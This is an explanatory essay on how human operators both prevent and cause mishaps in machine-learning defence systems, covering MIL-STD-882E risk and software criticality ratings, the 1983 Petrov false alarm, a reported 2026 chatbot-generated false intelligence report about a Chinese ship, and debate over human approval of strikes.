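# Human operators as safeguard and source of risk in machine-learning defence systems

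## Mishaps, operators and what machine learning changes

Machine learning (ML) is a technique by which a computer program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it in many kinds of equipment. Some systems pick out vehicles and people in drone video. Others rank incoming missiles for an air-defence crew, steer uncrewed aircraft and boats, or propose plans to a headquarters. The British defence ministry's rules for AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, cover object recognition in surveillance, command and control, decision aids, and large language models (the models behind chatbots) for personnel work. The Pentagon already uses a general chatbot officially, and the Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) explains how to look up military standards with it. The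 stakes are higher when an intelligence analyst asks a similar model to summarise what is known about a suspected target.

People operate nearly all of these systems. The same operator, with the same training and habits, can stop a mishap that a badly designed system was about to cause or contribute to one in a system that was otherwise safe. Safety engineers have long known about both effects. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe a person who stands by to intervene when something goes wrong as a safety function whose reliability designers have to argue for like any other. They warn against "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as the answer to every hazard, and they point out that an operator who misreads the state of an uncrewed vehicle creates a risk. Taking people out of the system, the prospect behind the Department of Defense's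 *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removes both the safeguard and the source of error, so it makes a system safer only if operators were adding more risk than they removed.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

System safety is the engineering discipline that finds hazards, rates their risk and reduces it over a system's life. The US military takes its terms from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event or chain of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens someone, damages or destroys equipment or property, or harms the environment. If an image classifier tends to confuse school buses with missile launchers, the hazard exists from the day the classifier enters service, and the mishap happens when somebody fires at a bus.

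"Unintentionally" applies to the harm, so a deliberate act can still end in a mishap. The crew that fires at the bus means to fire, but believes it is hitting a launcher. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) therefore lists firing on unintended targets among its example mishaps, along with accidental weapon release and vehicle collisions. Harm to the intended enemy does not count as a mishap. In the guide's example, an armed weapon is in an unsafe state during transport but in a safe state while engaging a target, "except to the enemy".

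If an air-defence crew holds fire on a real missile and the missile kills people on the base, those deaths may not count as a mishap, because the attacker intended them. Alexander and colleagues argue that any failure of performance in military use can lead to deaths, so safety must not automatically take priority over performance. An operator who becomes more reluctant to fire may well cause fewer mishaps but let more of the people under protection die.

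Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories. The worst, Catastrophic, includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more, and the mildest, Negligible, includes losses under $100,000. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A separate level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. A fatal strike on a bus, for example, is Catastrophic. If engineers judge it likely to happen sometime in the system's life (Occasional), the risk is High. At Remote the risk is Serious, and at Improbable it is still Medium. An operator who catches wrong labels lowers the probability of such a strike but not its severity, because a strike the operator fails to stop kills just as many people.

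The standard remains in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended edition of September 2023 as current, and the Department of the Air Force's local safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still refers to the standard's High risk level.

*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft US programme for reporting "covered AI incidents", a newer term that partly overlaps with "mishap". These incidents include events where an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, runs outside its approved limits, or materially degrades performance. The term therefore covers near misses, which "mishap" excludes. But in each of these events the fault lies with the AI system, so an operator who misuses a system that is working properly could cause a mishap that is not a covered AI incident.

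### Who counts as an operator

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide distinguishes a "command entity", the human with authority over an uncrewed system, from a "control entity", the human or software with permission to control it, and uses "operator" only for a human control entity. This definition suits a drone pilot but fits a targeting chain badly, because an analyst may pass on a label and a commander may approve a strike without either of them touching the controls. In what follows, "operator" means anyone who directs or supervises the system or acts on its output, which includes both the analyst and the commander.

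An older dispute concerns whether this person is part of the system at all. The Department of Defense includes personnel in its definition of a system, along with hardware, software and data. Alexander and colleagues call the matter controversial and offer a working compromise, in which engineers analyse the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator as a single unit. They also acknowledge that this is risky, because an analysis that includes only one operator tends to place the blame on that person.

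### Using a machine and teaming with one

In its test guidance of April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) distinguishes human systems integration (HSI) from human-machine teaming (HMT). HSI covers the design, development and support practices that let people use a technology effectively, efficiently and safely. HMT is a special case of HSI in which the human and the machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. For HMT, the office points to a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) of that institute hold that all three conditions must be met. A machine that handles inputs instead of goals, and performs only the functions assigned to it, is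 a tool.

An analyst who loads a satellite photograph into a classifier and gets the label "launcher" is using a tool. The classifier changes nothing on the ground and does not adjust its work to the analyst's. Wojton and colleagues give a search-and-rescue mission as their example of a real team. A drone chooses which parts of a collapsed building to search. Once it locates someone alive, it signals a ground robot, which drags the person free and takes them to a human medic. All three work toward saving the survivor, each changes the state of the rescue, and each must coordinate the timing of its work with the others.

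DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-based Mission Software Applications* (2024), on Army aviation, also puts assistance to a human and human-AI teaming on separate levels. *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition of a team, which requires only at least one human and one machine working collaboratively towards a common objective. A generous reading of that definition could include the analyst and the classifier.

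The difference matters for testing. Wojton and colleagues argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its members, so testers must measure the team as well. They also hold that existing measures already adequately describe how people use tools. This second claim seems doubtful where safety is concerned, because an analyst can approve a wrong label from a tool as easily as from a teammate. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the technical artefact's performance and reliability and has left out how it is integrated with operators. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats HSI and HMT as separate critical areas for testing, and adds emergent behaviour and calibrated trust, meaning trust that leads people to rely on a system about as much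 as its performance warrants.

### Four combinations

The operator's two roles and the system's two conditions give four cases. In the table, "system" means the equipment without its crew, and the examples are invented.

| | Operator prevents a mishap | Operator contributes to a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound system** | An air-defence display correctly marks an aircraft with a dead transponder as unidentified. The operator raises the crew by radio, learns that it is an airliner and holds fire. | A classifier correctly labels a lorry as civilian. The operator, convinced by an earlier report that it carries rockets, overrides the label and approves a strike. |
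| **Flawed system** | A classifier whose training pictures all came from deserts labels a snow-covered school bus a missile launcher. The operator checks the live video and rejects the label. | The same classifier makes the same error. The operator approves the strike without opening the video. |

The operator rejects the classifier's label in both cases, which saves the bus but destroys the lorry. When deciding, the operator cannot directly see which row of the table applies. The divisions between rows are also less firm than they look. If the display showed the word "civilian" without giving a reason, an investigator might call the lorry case a flaw in the interface and move it down a row. The following sections test whether each real mishap fits in a single cell.

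### What machine learning changes

With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, programmers write code to do it, and reviewers compare the two. Tools can check that the tests have exercised every decision in the code. ML disrupts the first step. *The Safety of Autonomy* explains that developers train the system on data that stand in for experience of the task, and so never define its objectives directly. For a system that recognises launchers, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the labels on example pictures. Nobody writes a rule for what a launcher looks like.

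Reading a machine-learning system's code reveals little about its decisions, because the code is mostly general arithmetic that could serve a launcher detector or a cat detector equally well. The difference lies in the weights, which a reviewer cannot read as reasons. Reviewers are left with testing, but the Department of Defense concedes in its 2021 guide that functions learned from experience may have no software specification to verify, and that no finite amount of testing is certain to reveal every possible outcome.

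A learned model is most dependable on inputs that resemble its training data. The same guide names the gap between training data and real mission data as a cause of undesirable behaviour. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) also requires data that represent the operational scenario, and raises the concern that an adversary could slip false examples into a training set. Failures on unfamiliar inputs tend to come in clusters. The desert-trained classifier may be right for months and then misclassify every bus on the first morning of snow. An error rate from a summer trial and the operator's own good experience with the system are therefore both a poor basis for a probability level.

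Nor does the machine reliably signal that it is out of its depth. Many classifiers finish by converting a raw score *z* for each label into a share of 100 per cent, by the formula

share of label *i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*).

Suppose a model with three labels gives an object raw scores of 5 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for lorry. The launcher's share is then about 98 per cent. If every score were 4 lower, as might happen with an object that doesn't closely resemble any of the three, the share would still be 98 per cent, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. It has no option for "none of these", so even a school bus must get one of the three labels. Developers can adjust the shares to match the error rates they see in tests, but the adjustment is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the mission. Chatbots have a similar weakness, since they can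 produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

The Department of Defense points out that learning after validation nullifies the validation, and that one machine in a family of identical ones may come to behave differently from the rest. It advises that operators be able to switch learning off, and that newly learned behaviour be kept out of safety functions until someone has validated it. According to the department, most learning takes place offline, so operators will usually encounter changes as new software versions. A version that handles snow better may be worse at dusk, and the crew will still have habits formed on the old version.

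Johnson and colleagues trace the new risks in weapons decisions to three sources: the nature of AI systems, the role of data, and human-machine teaming. Under the first, they describe AI systems as non-deterministic and adaptive, which is too broad. A classifier with fixed weights will normally classify the same image the same way every time. The difficulty is that nobody can say in advance how it will classify a new one. The rest of their list has support outside defence. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK's nuclear regulator published, also lists data-driven behaviour, unexpected behaviour and human-AI interaction among the challenges of assuring AI.

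On the third source, Johnson and colleagues link the operator's role to the time available. With enough time, a person can weigh the options before a weapon fires. They accept that an engagement may have to run in a more automated mode when a threat leaves very little time, and the operator, who is supposed to catch the machine's errors, then has the least opportunity to do so.

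## What an operator needs in order to stop a mishap

Lack of time is one of several reasons an operator may fail to catch a machine's error. To stop a mishap, an operator must notice that something may be wrong, have information that does not come from the machine, understand it, have time to act on it, and have both the authority and the means to intervene. If any of these five conditions is missing, the operator can succeed only by luck.

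### The five conditions

Operators struggle to notice an error when the machine gives no sign of one. A classifier trained on desert images that labels a snow-covered bus a launcher shows the same confidence as when it is correct, so the analyst has to question the label unprompted. Too many warnings can be as bad as none. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, give the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an example of an accident caused by a high number of alarms and a high workload.

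Information is independent only if it is unaffected by the fault that misled the machine. Live video may be enough in the case of the bus, but if the same software also chooses which few seconds of video the analyst sees, the clip and the label can both mislead. Distance makes the problem worse, because a remote operator cannot look directly at the scene as a soldier on the spot can. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that a remote operator's sensory contact with the machine runs through the interface (the screens and controls).

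The analyst then has to interpret the video. An analyst who knows that every training picture came from a desert will treat snow as a reason for doubt, but one who doesn't know this may attribute the odd shape to camouflage.

An operator needs enough time to intervene. Johnsen and Park report that people in a critical situation can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. Their evidence comes from civil industries such as oil and gas, so the figure is only a rough guide for military work, but an air-defence crew facing a short-range rocket may have less than a minute.

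At the last step, an operator needs both the authority and the technical means to intervene. An analyst who sees the error may have no authority to hold up the strike, and a commander who does may have no way to control the missile after launch. Puscas describes the interface as the means by which operators monitor a weapon and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. This requires a usable interface and operators who are adequately trained on it.

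### Why five good links make a weak chain

Suppose trials show that each condition holds on 90 per cent of occasions. If the conditions are independent of one another, the chance that all five hold at once is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

An operator who looks dependable at every step would therefore miss about four errors in ten. If a single condition were improved to 99 per cent, the operator would still catch only 65 per cent of errors. For the operator to catch 90 per cent, every condition has to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

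This multiplication assumes that the failure of one condition makes the others no more and no less likely to fail. The rule that holds in all cases uses conditional probabilities. With N for noticing, I for independent information, U for understanding, T for time and A for authority and means,

P(stop) = P(N) × P(I | N) × P(U | N, I) × P(T | N, I, U) × P(A | N, I, U, T),

where the bar means "given that". Five conditions that each hold 90 per cent of the time can give any total between 50 and 90 per cent. The total is 50 per cent if the failures never coincide, because each condition then spoils a different tenth of the occasions. It is 90 per cent if they always coincide.

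In practice the five conditions probably tend to fail together. A rush that leaves no time also keeps the analyst from opening the video and thinking about it. Such clustering raises the operator's average success rate above 59 per cent, but the average can then mislead. In the extreme case, all five conditions hold on nine days out of ten and none holds on the tenth, which gives an average of 90 per cent. If the machine's errors also fall on the tenth day, because a snowstorm or a surprise attack disrupted both the classifier and the crew, the operator catches none of them.

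### A false missile warning in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an American missile approaching, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' signals. He had to judge whether the warning was real and report to commanders. The country's leaders would then have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

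Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already very tense. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that President Reagan had announced plans for a missile shield that spring, and that three weeks before the alarm the Soviet military had shot down an airliner bound for Seoul, killing 269 people. The Soviet Union feared retaliation and was on alert.

Petrov judged the warning false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes this as a risky decision not to alert his superiors. Petrov later said he did telephone them, but to report a malfunction. He explained that an American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon, so he had to decide before radar could confirm or refute the warning.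 He later estimated that he had about an even chance of being right. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

All five conditions held, some of them barely. The small number of missiles made Petrov suspicious, and he knew enough about the system to think a fault plausible. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, which left him minutes to judge the alarm. He did not control the Soviet arsenal, but he had enough means to intervene because he could tell the people who did that the alarm was false.

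Independent information was the condition least well met in Petrov's case. He had no second sensor to consult in time and relied on a general belief that a nuclear war would begin with a large attack. If the fault had produced five hundred false launches, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the warning.

Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on, so nobody can say that a war would have followed. One success doesn't show how often duty officers catch false alarms, because an officer who had passed on the warning and seen a general dismiss it would be much less famous. People also made the decisions when the armed forces in which Petrov served destroyed the airliner that same month.

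### A false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

Keating suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. The United States and China jointly stated in 2024 that AI should not have authority to launch them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that this welcome consensus overshadows another danger, that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. An incident during the 2026 Iran war came close to that, although it involved no decision to use nuclear weapons.

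Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* is the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

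Four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's role in it and the mistake.

CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Most retellings attribute the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to a single source, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two. Keating adds that CNN's report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. How it came to light matters most here, because the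 officials may have caught the error through a routine check that would work again, or by luck.

The table sets Petrov beside the two groups of people in the ship case.

| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | The analyst, 2026 | The officials, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a possible fault | Yes: five missiles seemed too few | Apparently not | Yes, but late, for reasons not publicly known |
| Independent information | Little: a belief about how an attack would look | Within reach: the intelligence on the manifest | The underlying intelligence |
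| Understanding | Knew the system was new and fallible | Took a wrong identification as sound | Recognised the error |
| Time | Minutes | No publicly known deadline | Just enough |
| Authority and means | Could report a malfunction | Could have withheld the report | Could halt the operation |

The analyst seems to have been better placed than Petrov to check the machine, because the source material was at hand and, as far as anyone has reported, no missile was in flight. The analyst still failed to meet the first condition, and then made it harder for everyone else to meet by using AI a second time. A reader who sees a chatbot's answer knows what it is, but Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst had the finding put into a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

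Several readers are much more likely to catch an error in a report if they check it independently. If three readers each have a 59 per cent chance of catching the error and work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93 per cent. If all three rely on the same document and none goes back to the sources, the second and third readers add almost nothing, though the report may look well checked. The ship report seems to have spread widely because readers agreed with it without checking it independently.

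Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that US officials told CNN there is no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools produce, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. The Indian Express adds that some intelligence officials felt pressure to produce and share reports faster.

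The chatbot produced the wrong identification, but it became a military matter only because an analyst accepted it and sent it on. The incident belongs in two cells of the earlier table because the system was flawed, and one person passed on its error before others stopped it. Supporters of human oversight can fairly count this as a success, although aircraft were already in the air when the error was caught.

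### What the American rule requires

The best-known US rule on human judgement over weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, would not have covered the analyst's chatbot. The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to a general chatbot that helps write intelligence reports.

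CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy of the directive that the revision left this wording unchanged. The phrase had long been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association observed that the new edition, like the old one, did not clarify what "appropriate levels" means. The sentence covers what a design must make possible and does not require a person to approve each shot, or to think hard before doing so.

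Other parts of the directive, which does not rely on human judgement alone, fill some of this gap. According to the Department of Defense's summary, people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must also have shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

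The 2023 edition still appears to be in force, since Military Times cited its requirement as current in September 2026, but several writers want changes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the definitions. A US Army War College monograph (2026) urges the department to stop focusing so narrowly on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on, and to define appropriate judgement across the whole engagement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to write a minimum of human involvement into law, and describes the spread of machine learning into more kinds of military work as a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

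### The argument for human approval

Behind the directive, and behind much of the policy debate, is the belief that a person's approval makes a weapon or a decision aid safer. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, observes that most proposals for managing the risks of AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or judgement. The argument needs four premises:

1. A person really decides before the machine's output leads to harm.
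2. That person can tell a good output from a bad one.
3. That person has the time and the freedom to refuse a bad one.
4. Human involvement stops more mishaps than it adds.

The first three premises show only that an operator's approval can stop some mishaps. Unless the fourth also holds, operators might cause as many mishaps as they prevent.

All four came under attack in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights, and Military Times reported the testimony.

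Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether the person who approves a strike is really deciding. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. By the time the button appears on the screen, software may already have chosen the target, ranked it and selected the evidence. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI compresses the steps leading to a strike, it is hard to determine afterwards whether a person exercised meaningful judgment.

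Keating cites Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza, as an example of approval without decision. The magazine *+972* reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a hundred of every thousand recommendations would be wrong. Reviewers who caught 59 per cent of those errors would still approve 41 of them, while reviewers who caught none would approve all hundred.

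Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, gave reasons to doubt that people can recognise a bad output. Statistical systems fail differently from traditional software, because a relatively small change in the input can substantially change the result. It can also be hard to reconstruct how a more complex system reached a recommendation. Chapa wanted policymakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a given environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He also called for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

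Mysyshyn also cautioned that a person who supervises several AI systems may not have time to recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurs, and said that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The Pentagon wants this speed. Its 2023 AI adoption strategy named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Commanders have good reasons to want speed when missiles are incoming, but faster decisions leave less time for anyone to object.

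Keating suspects that the humans who work with AI may behave in riskier ways than the AI itself. He reads the ship incident as a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Some human errors occur long before anyone reviews a target. Mysyshyn pointed out that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. An approver who shares it will not correct it either. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar point about commanders, who decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. He also warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

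Heller (2023) raises the same doubt from the other side of the debate. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. A fair comparison would use the people who actually go to war, who may be tired, frightened or new to the job.

The public has little data on whether human involvement helps on balance. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether AI was involved in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing.

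These objections don't justify removing human operators. Mysyshyn wanted tests to cover realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt a system, which would make little sense if their interventions were worthless. The objections weaken the claim that operator approval is a sufficient safeguard, but a well-placed person may still catch things a machine would miss.

### What people still catch

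In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends that possibility with an example of his own failure. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

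He had several sources of information that all agreed, but agreement is weak evidence when everyone expects to see the same thing. The intercepts may have led the snipers to expect enemies, and the snipers' report may have done the same to the gunners. Ramos does not say whether this happened, but it would explain how all three confirmations could be wrong.

Ramos argues that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but that a person should still have made the decision. He reasons that close ground combat requires judgement about intent and context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers weigh behaviour and social cues to tell which, while a computer compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned.

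The hearing opened with an incident that supports him. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and ordered the squad to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system trained to detect people firing machine guns would have labelled them correctly without recognising that they were celebrating.

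Kirkuk is strong evidence that people can catch such errors, and the five conditions help to explain why Ellison did. He saw the man's face directly, not on a screen. He understood the expression, had a moment to act, and commanded the soldiers who were about to shoot. An analyst who approves a label from another continent has few of these advantages. Ramos's argument is therefore most convincing when the operator is at the scene, which is also the situation he applies it to. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. He also claims that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in close combat, but this is a prediction about machines in general, and neither Khowst nor Kirkuk can establish it.

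*Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that people exercise control mainly when they design a system, and that real-time oversight cannot reliably rescue a poorly built one. This does not rule out human involvement during use. Puscas sets out three kinds of control that can work together: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it may operate; and supervision while it is in use. Supervision is meant for cases where the other two fall short or circumstances on the ground change.

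A commander could forbid the use of the desert-trained classifier in snow. The commander can decide this weeks before the first flight, without having to react quickly or review the video again. The analyst would then mostly face errors that nobody had foreseen, so nobody could have prepared the analyst for them.

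## How hazard analysis counts the operator as a safety measure

In the United States, safety engineers use MIL-STD-882E to assess a system long before any crew has to handle an unforeseen error. How closely they must examine its software depends partly on whether a person can step in before the software does harm. Adding an operator can therefore reduce the analysis required for a target recogniser, even if nobody has measured how often operators catch its mistakes.

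### From severity to level of rigour

Engineers normally rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap. For software, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) replaces probability with how much control the software has, because the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine. Records of past failures help engineers estimate that probability for a valve, since thousands of identical valves are in service, but most software serves only one application.

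Engineers first put the possible mishap into one of the four severity categories, then put the software function into one of five control categories. They look up the pair in a table, which gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing the programme must carry out.

The control categories depend on what the software can do and who or what can stop it. In these definitions, a "control entity" can be a person, and "safety-significant" describes anything that could contribute to a mishap of any severity.

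| Control category | Definition, with the standard's key phrases |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software controls safety-significant hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity". |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software controls such hardware, "allowing time for predetermined safe detection and intervention by independent safety mechanisms". Or it displays information "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action". |
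| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Software issues commands "requiring a control entity to complete the command function", and the system has "redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition". Or it generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such mechanisms. |
| 4. Influential | Software gives the operator "information of a safety-related nature" as a basis for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap. |
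| 5. No safety impact | Software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information. |

Combined with severity, the categories give these indices:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further work.

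This table sets the minimum work that engineers must do before they can judge the software's contribution to risk. The Department of Defense states that the table is not itself an assessment of risk. If a function moves from index 1 to index 2, engineers are allowed to examine it less closely, which is reasonable only if they can rely on something else to prevent the mishap.

A programme may leave the work undone, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

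### One recogniser, several ratings

Suppose a learned model identifies hostile vehicles for a gun turret that guards a base. A wrong identification could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the turret fires by itself and nobody can stop it in time, the model belongs in category 1. Its index is then 1, and the programme has to analyse the code.

The designers now add a button that an operator must press before the turret can fire. The software issues a command that a person has to complete, which matches the opening words of category 3. The index changes to 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code. The model's weights, training pictures and error rate stay the same.

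The full definition of category 3 calls for more than a button. It also calls for redundant, independent mechanisms, and an accompanying note assumes "redundant sources of safety-significant information" and enough time to respond. An operator who sees only the recogniser's label has no second source of information, so that arrangement arguably belongs in category 2, where a software fault can let the mishap happen. The index would then still be 1.

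| Use of the same recogniser | Category | Index | Code analysis required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself, and nobody can stop it | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Fires by itself after a delay, in which an independent safety mechanism can stop it | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Fires on approval, and the operator sees only the recogniser's label | 3 on a loose reading, 2 on a strict one | 2 or 1 | No or yes |
| Fires on approval, and the operator has time, a separate source of information and independent fault detection | 3 | 2 | No |

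The operator's chance to veto the shot does not change the index here, because categories 1 and 2 both give index 1 for a Catastrophic mishap. It would change the index for a Critical mishap, such as injuries that put three people in hospital.

The designers would struggle to justify category 4 for the turret. The standard uses "safety-related" only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, although its table of indices includes an entry for an influential (category 4) function with a Catastrophic outcome. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, treat category 3 as the safest rating available when the possible mishap is Catastrophic and the software controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. They also observe that severity, category and index are the same whether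 or not a function uses machine learning. The rating therefore does not account for what makes learned software so hard to examine.

### The Navy's review problem

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) certifies the US Navy's weapons as safe under MIL-STD-882E. It funded Nagy and Sivapragasam's research because its reviewers would soon have to judge weapons that contain machine learning. For conventional software at index 1, the code-level work includes tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a programme probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned model.

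Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe a recogniser that has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower and is right 90 per cent of the time. They treat the remaining 10 per cent as the chance of picking a church or hospital as the target. This doesn't quite follow, since some of the errors would be missed launchers, but that accuracy would still be alarming in a weapon.

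Their solution is to make the function less critical. If a person takes part in it, they reason, the criticality rating falls and the programme no longer needs a code check. The slides for the same work, Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, set the argument out almost as a proof. In slightly fuller form it runs:

1. A critical function needs scrutiny at a set level of rigour.
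2. For the most critical functions, that level of rigour includes code review.
3. Code review of a machine-learning function is not practicable.
4. The function is critical because it acts with no human monitoring or intervention.
5. Therefore a programme that wants to avoid code review has to make the function less autonomous.

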